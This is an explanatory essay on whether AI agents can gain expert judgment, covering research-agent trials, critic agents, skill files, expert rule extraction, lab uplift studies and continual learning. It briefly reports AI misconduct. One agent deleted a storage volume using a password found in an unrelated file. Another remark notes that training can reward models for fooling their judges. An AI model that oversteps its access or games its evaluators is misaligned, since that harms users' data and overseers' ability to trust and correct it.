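Researchers, too, rely on taste when they decide which results are worth publishing. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an agent the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 worth of model use and powerful processors. Researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agent's work as if reviewing it for the conference.

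The agent, Claude Opus 4.8 in the OpenClaw harness, did the engineering without help. It reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments, which most of the collaborators surveyed beforehand had not expected. The graders found its first hypotheses sensible and similar to their own, but they rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

One question was how to detect when new data no longer resemble the data that a model for tables can handle. The agent tried six approaches and dropped all of them within 14 hours, after small tests on artificially altered data. It then wrote a paper arguing that no such method could exist. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called this a "'proof by example' fallacy". For the other question, about the personas that language models adopt, the agent had set aside 42 hours for exploration but settled on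 a method after five.

The agent sent its drafts to AI reviewers, which raised many of the objections that the human graders later made. But the reviews listed fatal flaws alongside minor ones, and the agent gave them similar weight, so the relevance problem arose even though the objections were written out. The agent usually responded by adding caveats and narrowing its claims.

The agent also misjudged its time and budget. Both runs ended with more than half of the money for model use unspent, and in one the agent declared its paper finished seven hours before the deadline, shortly after another rejection. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that agents are poor at estimating how much they can do in an hour because they learned from data about people, who can't revise a paper hundreds of times in an afternoon. If so, training on more human writing would not fix the problem, though training on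 records of agents' own work might.

Some of the failures had simpler causes. The agent ignored page limits it had acknowledged earlier, probably because it lost instructions when it summarised its growing record. A bug also forced its harness to restart 14 times in one run and five times in the other. The agent lost some context each time, though both papers failed in similar ways.

GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer model, did not do much better when the researchers repeated the experiment on the tables question with it in OpenAI's Codex harness. It found a real dataset, whereas Opus 4.8 had relied mostly on artificial changes, but its experiments were again too small to settle the question. It also made the opposite mistake with its budget, spending all $3,000 in just over two days with nearly 100 hours left. The researchers could not test Fable 5 because Anthropic had deliberately limited that model's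 abilities in frontier AI research.

Two research questions are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers. The agent also had to submit a paper, so it couldn't just report that it had failed. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively, and that their coauthors disagree about whether the agent lacked creativity, lacked judgment or got stuck on its first ideas. But the graders' verdict on the papers was clearly negative, and the agent's own reviewer never recommended acceptance either.

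### Can a second model supply the judgment?

If an agent can't judge its own work, another agent might do it instead. In the later freelance tests, a critic agent opened each file, took screenshots and compared the work with the brief, and the worker agent then revised it. The Center for AI Safety found the critic especially useful because worker agents were too optimistic about their own output, but the Center did not publish scores with and without the critic.

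The same approach worked badly in the shop. To stop Claudius giving money away, Anthropic gave it a manager, a second agent named Seymour Cash. The number of discounts fell by about 80 per cent, but Cash approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, and refunds tripled. Both agents ran on the same model, and Cash shared many of Claudius's blind spots.

How much a critic helps probably depends on the type of fault. If a critic reports that a file is empty, the worker knows what to do, whereas an objection to the premise of a research paper may require the worker to throw away days of work. The critic also has to be able to see the fault. When the Center for AI Safety built an automated judge for the freelance projects, it accepted 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's work, while people accepted 6.3 per cent. The judge struggled to operate the professional software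 it needed to find faults like the malformed bathroom.

### Would a new employee do better?

When an agent fails because it lacks knowledge, a new employee would fail for the same reason. No newcomer knows why a developer wrote a strange line of code five years ago, and Crane himself didn't know what his token could do.

The freelance and research tests also set a higher bar than a comparison with newcomers would. The freelancers Mazeika and colleagues recruited had worked an average of 2,341 hours on Upwork, and the researchers had spent months on their questions. A new graduate student given six days would probably have a paper rejected too. None of these studies gave the same work to inexperienced people, so they can't show how far agents fall short of newcomers.

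But some of the failures don't look like beginners' mistakes. A new shop assistant who agreed that a discount made no sense probably wouldn't bring it back within days. A new programmer might not know what was on a storage volume, but most would hesitate to delete it with a password they had found in an unrelated file. Abdelwahab adds that people who realise they have made a mistake stop and ask for help, while agents tend to carry on and may make things worse. He gives no figures for this, and his company had reason to emphasise the agent's part in the deletion.

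Employers also tolerate a beginner's mistakes because they expect the beginner to stop making them. Claudius ran the shop for about a month, could consult its notes, and had customers who told it what it was doing wrong, yet Anthropic found that it did not reliably learn from its mistakes. The shop later improved largely because Anthropic used newer models and people rewrote the instructions and provided better tools.

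## Can expert judgment be extracted from people and given to a model?

The people who rewrote the shop's instructions were passing on what they knew about running a business. Many companies would like to give a model what their engineers, accountants and salespeople know. They can ask experts to explain how they work, write instructions for the model, or grade its output. They can also train the model to copy what experts do, or have it work out the experts' rules from their past decisions.

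### Asking experts to explain

An interviewer usually goes through real cases with an expert and asks what she noticed, what else she considered and why she decided as she did, or has her think aloud while she works. The interviewer then turns what she says into a decision tree or a list of if-then rules, much as the builders of expert systems did.

Interviews work best for relational tacit knowledge, which people could explain but haven't. The interviewer still has to ask the right question, because nobody on the finance team will mention March in an interview about invoices unless asked about it. Interviews capture much less somatic and collective tacit knowledge. Like Polanyi's cyclist, a skilled worker may give a false account of what her hands do, and a baker who knows when a loaf is too odd to sell may only be able to say that it looks wrong.

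The Brookings commentary *Why gen AI can't fully replace us (for now)* argues that somebody has to extract tacit knowledge and put it into words before AI can use it. Face recognition is a counterexample, since AI learned it without anyone stating the rules. The difficulty is getting examples that contain the knowledge.

### Writing instruction files

Experts can also write directly for the model. A popular format, called a skill, is a folder containing a page of instructions and sometimes examples or working code. The agent reads a short description of each folder and opens the ones that seem useful, without any change to its weights.

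*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such files help by running 18 combinations of model and harness on 87 tasks, with and without human-written files. A file could explain how to do a kind of job but not give the answer to the test task. The files raised the average pass rate from 33.9 to 50.5 per cent. The gain was 28.8 percentage points in natural science but only 11.6 in software engineering and 9.7 in mathematics, probably because models have already been trained on a great deal of text about programming and mathematics. Some of the gain may have come from the working code in the files rather than the advice.

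When agents wrote their own files before starting, they did 8.1 to 11.5 points worse than with no files. Some never opened what they had written, and others followed mistakes they had stated confidently. The people who wrote files had evidently contributed something the models couldn't produce on request. Agents can do better if they revise their files after repeated trials. In *Skill∞* (Tao, Wu and colleagues, 2026), agents that did this reached 60.7 per cent, compared with 56.4 per cent for human-written files, but they learned from trial and feedback, not from experts.

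Files can also do harm. *SoK* (2026), a survey of research on skills, reports that files lowered the pass rate on 16 of 84 tasks in an earlier version of the benchmark. The largest drop, 39.3 points, was on a task where the model already did well and the file contradicted its approach. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, 2026) found that files describing a software project didn't generally help programming agents finish more tasks, and raised costs by over 20 per cent. The agents followed the instructions, but overviews of the project didn't help, presumably because an agent can read the code. The files were useful for stating non-standard practices, which an agent can't guess.

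Instruction files therefore seem to transmit mostly relational tacit knowledge. They don't convey the sense of when an instruction applies. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) found that performance dropped substantially when agents had to choose which files to load and pick the good ones from among irrelevant ones.

There is less evidence from inside companies. Bakal (2026), in *Knowledge Activation*, describes how Yahoo put institutional knowledge, such as deployment procedures, into 87 files. In a survey, 67 engineers reported saving an average of 2.6 hours a week. These are the engineers' own estimates, and Bakal, who works at Yahoo, devised the approach.

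### Marking work and copying it

Experts can instead write a rubric, or marking scheme, that developers use in reinforcement learning. For an AI maths tutor, it might give three points for finding the pupil's error, three for not giving away the answer and one for encouragement. Another model marks the tutor's replies against the rubric, and the marks serve as the reward.

The model gets no credit for anything the expert left off the rubric, and it may learn easy ways to earn points, such as opening every reply with "Great try!" The Remote Labor Index found that checklists miss much of what makes work good. The quality of the scores also depends on the marker's judgment in applying the rubric.

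An expert who can't list what makes a reply good can often say which of two replies is better. Developers can train a second model to predict her choices and use its predictions as the reward when training the original model. This could capture standards she has never stated, including some of what Collins calls collective tacit knowledge, as long as they affect her choices. But her choices don't reveal her reasons, and she may have preferred a reply because it was longer or more flattering.

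Developers can skip the marking by training the model on demonstrations. They record what the expert saw and what she did next, then adjust the weights until the model gives her action a high probability. Models learn to predict text by the same procedure. Nobody has to put anything into words, so demonstrations can capture social habits that show in behaviour, as well as somatic tacit knowledge if sensors record the movements.

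A recording leaves out whatever influenced the expert off camera, such as a phone call the day before. A model also learns little about recovering from mistakes from recordings of good work. If it departs from what the expert would do in 1 per cent of steps, it has a 63 per cent chance of departing at least once over 100 steps, and it may then face a situation the recordings don't cover. The models trained on efficient taxi routes had similar trouble with detours.

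### Turning decisions into rules

Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, tried having a model read experts' decisions and state the rules behind them. People can check a stated rule and learn from it, unlike a set of weights.

They used a collection of 700 online maths lessons for first to fifth graders, which Wang and colleagues had published earlier. Each excerpt ends with a child's mistake and is paired with two replies, one from the novice tutor who gave the lesson and one that an expert teacher wrote later. In one excerpt, Mike has four cookies and eats three, and the child says he has ten left. The novice praised the attempt and awarded a point. The expert also praised it, but then suggested drawing four cookies and erasing the three Mike ate.

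Wang's team had also interviewed four expert tutors about how they decide what to say, and condensed the answers into three steps. The tutor infers the type of error (for example, a guess or a careless slip), chooses a strategy from a list (such as giving a hint) and identifies the intention behind the strategy. Cho and colleagues treated these steps as the best explanation experts could give of their own decisions.

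They then gave 320 of the excerpts to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and asked it to extract the thinking process of expert maths teachers. Each excerpt contained both replies, so the model could compare what experts and novices did with the same mistake. It produced eight steps:

1. Identify the mistake.
2. Acknowledge the child's effort.
3. Clarify the concept.
4. Ask probing questions.
5. Give a corrective example.
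6. Encourage another attempt.
7. Check that the child has understood.
8. End with positive reinforcement.

For comparison, GPT-4o also wrote steps without seeing any lessons, and steps from the lessons with a limit of three.

Cho and colleagues tested the guidance in two ways. First, GPT-4o used each version to reply to mistakes in 122 excerpts that it hadn't seen. Then 456 people with no experience of maths tutoring, recruited online, each received one version or none. They saw three worked examples and replied to five mistakes. GPT-4o scored all the replies from 0 to 10 for usefulness and caring, and scored its own replies for sounding human as well. The novices' result is the average number of points by which they fell short of the expert who had answered the same child:

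| Guidance | GPT-4o's replies, points above no guidance | Novices' replies, points behind experts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.84 |
| Steps from interviews with experts | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| GPT-4o's steps, without lessons | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| GPT-4o's steps from lessons, limited to three | 0.62 | 0.46 |
| GPT-4o's steps from lessons, no limit | 0.72 | −0.09 |

With the eight steps, novices scored about as well as the experts. Their gap with the experts was 0.517 points smaller than that of novices given the experts' own stated steps, a statistically reliable difference. The comparison with the experts is less certain, because the margin of error runs from 0.78 points ahead of the experts to 0.61 points behind.

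The first test gave broadly similar results when the researchers repeated it with two Claude models from 2025, but not with the weaker Claude 3 Haiku. Extracting rules from behaviour apparently takes a fairly capable model.

### What the experts had failed to say

The detailed scores cast doubt on the paper's conclusion that the model uncovered tacit knowledge the experts couldn't articulate. About four-fifths of the novices' advantage over those with the interview steps came from their caring scores, which were 0.818 points higher. The difference in usefulness scores was small enough to be due to chance. The eight steps tell a tutor to begin with praise and end with encouragement, and around 60 per cent of the novices who had them opened with something like "Good try".

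Experts can say that a tutor should encourage a child, and they did in the interviews, where "Encourage the student" is one of ten named strategies and "Motivate the student" is one of ten intentions. A beginner given ten strategies still has to choose one, but can follow an instruction like "acknowledge the student's effort" immediately. Much of the gap may therefore come from how the interviewers wrote up the answers. When GPT-4o had to fit what it learned from the same lessons into three steps, none of them was about encouragement, and novices did no better with them than with the interview steps.

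Cho and colleagues also gave GPT-4o general tutoring tips, unrelated to maths, from two university websites. Its replies scored about the same overall as with the eight steps. The tips matched or beat the steps on caring but scored 0.4 and 0.6 points lower on usefulness. In a later version, where the model could search all 420 lessons set aside for training, its steps beat the tips overall. So the lessons did add something specific to teaching maths, but they added it in usefulness, where the eight steps have no reliable advantage over what the experts said in the interviews.

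The scoring is also a problem because GPT-4o wrote the steps, used them and marked the results. Grok 4 Fast, another company's model, gave similar marks, and so did eight experienced tutors, though the tutors agreed with GPT-4o less on usefulness (rank correlation 0.54) than on caring (0.79). None of the tests involved a child, so nobody knows which replies would have taught more maths.

GPT-4o's replies with the eight steps also scored 0.675 points higher than the experts' own replies, whereas a perfect copy of the experts' judgment would have scored the same. Perhaps the steps preserved what experts do at their best and removed their lapses, which would fit the finding that the model's replies varied less in quality. Or perhaps the marker preferred something the experts weren't trying to provide, such as more praise.

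### Two rules that fit the same cases

Even a rule that reproduced every expert decision on record might not be the expert's rule. Suppose a tutor sometimes gives a hint and sometimes works through an example, and a model has these four invented cases:

| Problem | Child's answer | Distance from right answer | Child's method | Tutor gave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 8 | 54 | 2 | Right, with a slip | Hint |
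| 23 + 19 | 41 | 1 | Right, with a slip | Hint |
| 12 × 5 | 17 | 43 | Added instead | Worked example |
| 30 × 4 | 34 | 86 | Added instead | Worked example |

The tutor's rule might be to give a hint when the child used the right method. But the model could just as well learn that she gives a hint when the answer is within ten of the correct one, because both rules fit all four cases.

Suppose a child says that 40 × 30 is 120. He multiplied correctly but lost a zero, so the tutor would give him a hint. Under its rule, the model would give him a worked example because his answer is 1,080 too low. Another child says that 2 × 3 is 5. She added instead of multiplying, so she needs a worked example, but the model would give her a hint because her answer is off by only one.

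A thousand more cases like the first four wouldn't distinguish between the rules, because closeness and method always go together in them. Distinguishing them requires a case with one but not the other. The model could construct such a case and present it to the tutor, who would decide what to do without having to explain why. This would avoid the limits of interviews and some of the gaps in the records.

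Cho and colleagues took their test cases from the same collection of lessons as the training cases, so the test would seldom expose a rule that fit those lessons by coincidence. They also scored the quality of the replies, not whether the steps led to the expert's choice. They argue that the model wasn't just copying a style, because it needed a fair number of lessons before its steps became reliably good, but recognising a style also takes several examples.

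GPT-4o may even have left out a distinction that the experts had made. Their first step separates a guess from a careless slip or a nearly right idea. In GPT-4o's version, the tutor finds the mistake and then praises the effort in every case, which might be the wrong response to a child who is typing random numbers to finish early.

The study's practical result is still valuable because a model produced guidance from old records that beginners could use straight away, without any new interviews. The guidance probably captured relational tacit knowledge and some social convention about how to speak to a child who is wrong. The study doesn't establish that the model extracted knowledge the experts couldn't put into words.

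### Knowledge for the hands

Somatic tacit knowledge is harder to pass on in writing, and biology provides the best test so far. Virologists wrote and reviewed the questions in the Virology Capabilities Test, which cover laboratory methods and troubleshooting experiments. Much of this is practical knowledge that textbooks tend to leave out. But the test is written. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports a high score for the developer's own model and treats it as a measure of knowledge, not of the ability to carry out a whole project.

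Models can pass such knowledge on to beginners on written problems. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026), novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate on written biology problems as novices with only the internet. The novices with models also beat experts on three of the four problem sets that had expert scores.

The results were very different in a real laboratory. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. Both groups worked for eight weeks without human guidance and could use the internet, but only one had access to the leading language models of mid-2025. Four people (5.2 per cent) in the group with models completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five (6.6 per cent) in the other group.

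So few people succeeded that the trial can't rule out a useful benefit. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40 and 19 per cent. At the rates they observed, they had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Afterwards, they pooled the results from all the tasks and estimated that models raised the chance of success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with models also tended to get further before they failed.

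Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model. This fits Collins's account, since a video shows movements that a written answer can only describe. But missing bodily skill doesn't explain all the results. The researchers had expected one task to be hard because it required tacit skills, but it turned out easier for both groups. On another task, the models often gave wrong answers, and a beginner may not have been able to tell that they were wrong. The models were about a year older than today's, so the trial is weak evidence of what current ones could teach.

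### Recording people at work

Some companies hope to collect demonstrations from ordinary work. In April 2026, Meta told its staff about the Model Capability Initiative, a programme to record keystrokes, mouse movements, clicks and occasional screenshots on the work computers of employees in the United States. According to News Ghana's *Meta to Track Employee Keystrokes and Mouse Clicks for AI Training*, which relays a Reuters report, Meta wanted examples of how people use computers because its models still struggled with tasks such as using dropdown menus and keyboard shortcuts. These tasks involve operating software, so even if the models had learned to do them perfectly, that would have shown little about whether they could learn judgment.

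The programme lasted about two months. More than 1,800 employees signed a petition against it, partly because the recordings could include passwords and immigration documents. In late June, an engineer found that people across the company could access the collected data, including private conversations, and Meta suspended the programme. Mathur (2026) reports in *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* that it was still suspended in mid-September.

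Little is known about the results. NDTV's *Meta Was Collecting Employee Data To Train Its AI*, citing Business Insider, reports that a manager said in July that Meta had not used the data to train its latest models. That month, Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, said that the data had been more useful than expected. Both statements could be true if Meta used the data only in experiments, but the company hasn't explained what it did with it.

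Recordings like these would capture what people do on screen but usually not why, as with the finance team's folder. The reasons are more likely to come up in conversation, as Collins and Thorne's argument about scientists suggests, but private conversations are among the things employees least want recorded.

Other firms plan to have their models learn from corrections as well as recordings. According to Tech.eu, the start-up Devotion AI Labs says its small models will continuously learn a company's undocumented know-how from its workflows and from experts' corrections, then add it to the prompts sent to a larger model. One founder gives the example of knowing which of five conflicting data sources the finance team trusts. A colleague could answer that in one sentence, so an agent that asked when sources conflicted might do just as well. The company says it is in talks with several large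 European firms, but the article gives no test results.

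## Can a system acquire judgment from its own experience?

People acquire much of their judgment by acting, seeing what happens and adjusting. But some professionals with decades of practice predict no better than a simple formula. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein started from opposite views of expert intuition. Kahneman had studied people's errors, and Klein had studied firefighters who sensed danger before they could explain it. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed that experience produces reliable judgment only under two conditions. The environment must be regular enough for the available cues to predict what will happen, and people must get plenty of practice with prompt, clear feedback.

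Experienced nurses in neonatal intensive care can often tell that a baby has an infection before a blood test confirms it. People who pick stocks or forecast politics many years ahead rarely develop such a skill, because the cues they rely on predict so little. Misleading feedback can be worse than none, because it can give people confidence in a skill they don't have. Kahneman and Klein repeat the story of an early 20th-century doctor who had hunches about which patients would develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands in between, so he infected the patients himself and his hunches appeared to be right.

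Both conditions describe the situation rather than the learner, so they are a useful test for machines too. The ARC-AGI-3 games met both almost perfectly, while an office often meets neither. A language model also needs somewhere to store what it learns, because its weights ordinarily don't change while it works.

### The era of experience

Silver and Sutton, two of the best-known researchers in reinforcement learning, expect experience to replace human writing as the main source of what AI systems know. Their April 2025 essay, *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, argues that systems that only imitate people probably can't surpass them at many important tasks. They think an agent should have a continuous stream of experience, so that a language tutor could follow one student for years and change its methods as it learned what worked. The agent should act through computers, sensors and laboratory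 instruments and observe the results, whereas a chatbot mostly exchanges text with a person. Its rewards should come from the consequences of its actions. It should also plan by using a world model to predict those consequences, such as how recommending a gym would change a user's sleep, and keep correcting that model.

Silver and Sutton's proposal about rewards matters most for judgment. An expert who rates a health agent's advice is guessing what the advice will do. Silver and Sutton call this prejudgement, and argue that it restricts the agent to strategies the expert can recognise as good. They would instead reward the agent for what happens to the user's heart rate or sleep. A person's opinion can count too if it reports a consequence, such as whether a cake was tasty when they ate it, rather than a prediction from the recipe.

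Silver and Sutton's main evidence is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that proves mathematical theorems. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and then generated 100 million more by trial and error, until it performed at medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad. A program checked every step, so AlphaProof had a perfectly regular environment and instant, unambiguous feedback. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that earlier reinforcement learning mastered closed problems with precisely defined rewards but never moved on to open-ended ones. They think agents with access to the real world can now do so.

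### A world too big to learn in advance

By October 2026, Sutton had founded the company Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed to build agents that never stop learning. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton objects even to the phrase "continual learning" because, he says, all learning used to be continual and needed no special word.

They start from the big world hypothesis, that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator. Everything an agent believes is therefore an approximation, and the best approximation depends on where the agent is. A system with limited capacity that works in one accounts department should know that department's habits in detail and other departments' habits roughly. If it moves to another department, it should learn the habits there in detail, even though neither department has changed. Prior training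 can't replace this learning, because nobody knows in advance which details the system will need.

For the same reason, Sutton and Javed call synthetic data, which a model or simulator generates for training, "a big mistake". A simulator contains only what its makers or its own training put into it. Silver and Sutton had objected more mildly that an improving agent will soon outgrow any fixed procedure for generating data. AlphaProof's millions of proofs were also machine-made, but an independent checker decided which were valid. The objection is therefore strongest when nothing outside the system tests what it generates.

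The big world hypothesis is plausible, and the finance team's March habit is a good example of a detail that no developer would put into a training set. But the hypothesis implies only that an agent must keep updating what it knows, and an agent can do that without changing its weights, for example by writing the habit in a file. Sutton and Javed need a further argument to show that the learning must happen in the network itself.

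### Why new learning overwrites old

Developers freeze a model's weights partly because of catastrophic forgetting, in which training a network on something new destroys what it learned earlier. Researchers described the problem in 1989, and a very small network is enough to show how it arises.

Suppose a network has two weights, *a* and *b*. For one kind of input, it outputs *a* + *b*, and the right output is 2. Training has set each weight to 1, so the network gets this right. Developers then train it on a second kind of input, for which it outputs *a* alone and should output 3. This training raises *a* to 3 and leaves *b* at 1. The network now gets the new input right, but its output for the old one has risen from 2 to 4.

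The network could have learned both lessons, since *a* = 3 and *b* = −1 would give two right answers. But nothing in the new examples pushed *b* down. If developers mix in some old examples, training finds a solution that fits both the old and the new. They do this with large models too, but it is slow and expensive, and they have to decide which old examples to keep.

Developers can also keep the original weights fixed and train a small set of new ones. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, a news article from January 2026, compares this to putting sticky notes in a cookbook, which works for small changes but wouldn't turn the book into a motorcycle repair manual. Google's Nested Learning, published in November 2025, divides a network into parts that change quickly and parts that change slowly, a design loosely based on the brain. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told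 Transformer that Nested Learning probably only makes the model "forget a little bit less".

A network can also lose the ability to learn. Shibhansh Dohare, Sutton and colleagues reported in *Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2024) that networks trained on a long series of tasks became worse at learning new ones, until they did no better than a much simpler network. Their remedy, continual backpropagation, repeatedly resets a few of the units that contribute least to the network's output, giving them small random values so that the network always has some fresh units to train.

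According to Sequoia Capital, Sutton considers catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind this algorithm. The published result is good evidence that resetting units keeps a network able to learn, but weaker evidence about forgetting, because training can still change the old units, as it changed *a* in the example.

Frozen weights also have advantages. If a model learned from every conversation, malicious users could teach it to be racist. The computer scientist Yejin Choi has pointed out that safety tests may no longer be valid if a model keeps learning after it is tested.

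### Patel's case against learning on the job

In a June 2025 post for the Dwarkesh Podcast, the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel argued that the lack of continual learning is the main reason companies can't use language models like employees. He had spent perhaps a hundred hours getting models to tidy transcripts and choose clips, and rated their work five out of ten. His human editors had started with less knowledge but improved every month by noticing small things about what he and his audience liked.

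He compared instructing a model to teaching the saxophone without letting anyone practise. One student tries to play and makes a mistake, so the teacher sends her away and writes down what went wrong. The next student reads the notes and tries to play Charlie Parker. No student will learn the saxophone this way, however good the notes become.

Patel's saxophone example makes the case look stronger than it is for office work, because playing the saxophone is mostly somatic tacit knowledge. An editor's sense of what makes a good clip is easier to put into words, though not entirely. His other example is harder to dismiss because it comes from software, where written notes should work most easily. He and Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had improved some code together. When its context window filled up, Claude Code summarised the session but left out the reason for the change, and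 afterwards it often undid the improvement.

Patel (2025) notes in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that AI companies pay for large numbers of training environments, simulated workplaces where a model practises skills such as building a financial model in Excel. He argues that most of this would be pointless if models could soon learn on the job, since people don't rehearse every program they might ever use. He quotes the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who describes billions of dollars going to experts for questions and worked examples and calls it "a large-scale reprise of the expert systems era".

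A company might reasonably reply that it is cheaper to teach a skill once and copy it to every user than to have each copy learn it. Patel accepts this for browsers and other common tools, but thinks most jobs depend on skills specific to one workplace. A biologist he met at a dinner spends time deciding whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher at the dinner said a model could easily learn this. But the model would have to learn it from the way that laboratory prepares its slides, and then somebody would have to build another training programme for the biologist's next small task.

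The purchases are evidence that companies didn't expect the models they were about to sell to learn on the job. They are weaker evidence about the longer term, because a company that expected a solution in three years would still need something to sell in the meantime. Patel himself expected early versions of on-the-job learning in 2026 and human-level learning within another five to ten years.

### Is the problem smaller than it looks?

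People at Anthropic were more optimistic. According to Transformer, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in August 2025 that there was some evidence that continual learning "is not as difficult as it seems". Sholto Douglas, a researcher there, predicted that it would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026. Neither statement included details that outsiders could check.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, gave a more specific reply to the Dwarkesh Podcast post. He thinks people learn on the job mostly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, which is roughly what reinforcement learning does. Models are worse at this because they learn less from each example and are less reliable at judging their own results, especially once training rewards them for fooling the judge. Greenblatt thinks both are differences of degree that are already shrinking. He also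 thinks that, on many tasks, models fail for other reasons before a lack of learning limits them.

Others think a model with fixed weights could learn enough by taking notes. *Prosaic Continual Learning*, an essay on an online forum, proposes that after each task a model writes a few short reminders, which stay in its context window, and longer documentation, which it can look up. Suppose the window holds a million tokens (words and parts of words) and the current task needs half of them. If the model does ten tasks a day and writes 1,000 tokens of reminders for each, the reminders will fill the other half in 50 days. By then the developer may have released a better model, which can condense the reminders and continue working from them.

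The essay says that its numbers are invented and that current models write poor notes. To write a good note, a model has to work out what it learned on the job rather than in training, then guess how a fresh copy of itself will read it. Patel's lost improvement is this kind of failure. But the essay argues that developers can train the skill directly by rewarding a model when the copies that read its notes do well.

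### Context, memory and weights

An agent can keep what it has learned in three places:

| Place | How a lesson gets there | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Context window | The harness keeps notes or records of past attempts in view | Space is limited, and the model has to process everything again for each task |
| External memory | The harness stores notes and retrieves a few for each request | The model sees only what the search finds |
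| Weights | The developer trains the model further | New lessons can overwrite old ones, and training usually needs many examples |

In November 2026, *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues) compared learning through the context window with learning through the weights. A small open-weight model, Qwen3.5-9B, worked through 109 tasks in four environments, including a software project and a company database. The researchers scored the model on each task before it could learn from that task, so a higher score meant that earlier tasks had helped. Without learning, the model succeeded 28.8 per cent of the time. Reinforcement learning alone raised this to 37.0 per cent, keeping past attempts in the context window raised it to 49.4, and doing both raised it to 51.6.

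The context window helped most because the model no longer had to find out how each environment worked. In one set of tasks, it almost stopped looking up the documentation for its apps. But it also stopped checking things that changed each time. In the database tasks, it increasingly submitted an answer without running a single query. Adding reinforcement learning restored much of the checking, probably because attempts that included a check earned more reward.

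The model had an advantage over any employee because it made 16 separate attempts at a task in each round, each in a fresh copy of the environment, and could compare the results. An agent that has deleted the only copy of a folder can't go back and try a different approach.

A preprint from the same month describes a model that changed its own weights without ordinary training. According to The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026), the model wrote code to edit its weights, and its best edit raised its accuracy on unseen maths problems from 57.2 to 63.8 per cent. Each session restarted from the original weights, so gains didn't accumulate. Smaller models either made no edit or broke themselves. Nobody had independently replicated the result by late November.

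### Facts that stay in storage

External memory can hold far more than a context window, but the agent has to find the right note at the right time. Most systems convert each note and each request into a list of numbers that reflects its subject and wording, then retrieve the notes closest to the request. This works if someone asks what they are allergic to. It fails if someone who once mentioned a tree-nut allergy asks for a macaron recipe, because the request doesn't resemble the note. The model has learned that macarons contain almond flour, but it can't connect that fact to the allergy because it doesn't have the note when the search runs.

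Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Keep It InMind*, built a test called InMind from 125 cases of this kind. In another, the user has a cat and later asks whether lilies would make a good centrepiece, and many lilies are toxic to cats. The researchers placed each fact in the middle of a long record of conversations, ran 38 more sessions and then asked two questions. One asked for the fact directly, and the other only made sense to answer with the fact in mind. GPT-5-mini wrote the answers:

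| Where the fact was | Recalled when asked directly | Applied to the indirect request |
|---|---|---|
| In the context window | not tested | 84.0% |
| In the best of six memory systems | 96.8% | 14.4% |
| In a plain search over old conversations | 97.6% | 16.0% |
| In a short profile that the model always saw | 98.4% | 68.8% |

The systems had stored the facts and the model could use them, but a search triggered by the indirect request found the right fact in at most 12 per cent of cases. Some of the suitable answers didn't depend on memory. One version of the plain search found the fact in 0.8 per cent of cases, yet the model gave a suitable answer in 9.6 per cent, presumably by adding a general warning.

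More searching didn't help. One system could take up to 15 steps but applied the fact in only 4.8 or 7.2 per cent of cases, depending on its settings. To find the note about the cat, an agent would first have to recall that lilies are toxic and then search for "cat". It would also have to consider every other person or animal that lilies might harm. Fodor worried that anything a person knows might turn out to be relevant, and the same worry applies to a store of ordinary notes.

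InMind doesn't show how often this happens in practice, because it discarded 700 of its first 1,000 cases for having too obvious a connection. GPT-5-mini also graded its own answers, and a model that warned about everything would have lost no points. On CORE-100, models that respected real obstacles often treated nonexistent ones as real too. The profile did well partly because its 200 lines had to describe only one person. An office has thousands of facts like those in the profile, and a person or system has to choose which to store permanently before knowing which will matter.

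Agents that work with company data have a similar problem. *What Happens When the Model Eats the Stack?* (Liana Patel, Jha and colleagues, September 2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol answered questions about databases in about a quarter of the steps that o3 had needed a year earlier. But it still spent a substantial share of those steps finding out what the tables contained, even though it had done so for earlier questions. The paper attributes over 60 per cent of its remaining failures to poor knowledge of the data, such as using the wrong table. That share also includes cases where the model misunderstood the question, and GPT-5.6 Sol classified the failures itself.

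The researchers let the agent study the databases and the records of 12 sample tasks, then write itself a short guide. With the guide, which cost about a dollar to produce, its accuracy on other questions rose by 19 percentage points. In SkillsBench, agents that wrote their own instructions before starting work had done worse than with no instructions. This agent may have done better because it had some experience to draw on. A guide more than 60 times as long, which described the tables in detail, saved the agent some exploration but slightly lowered its accuracy.

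### How much do agents learn from experience?

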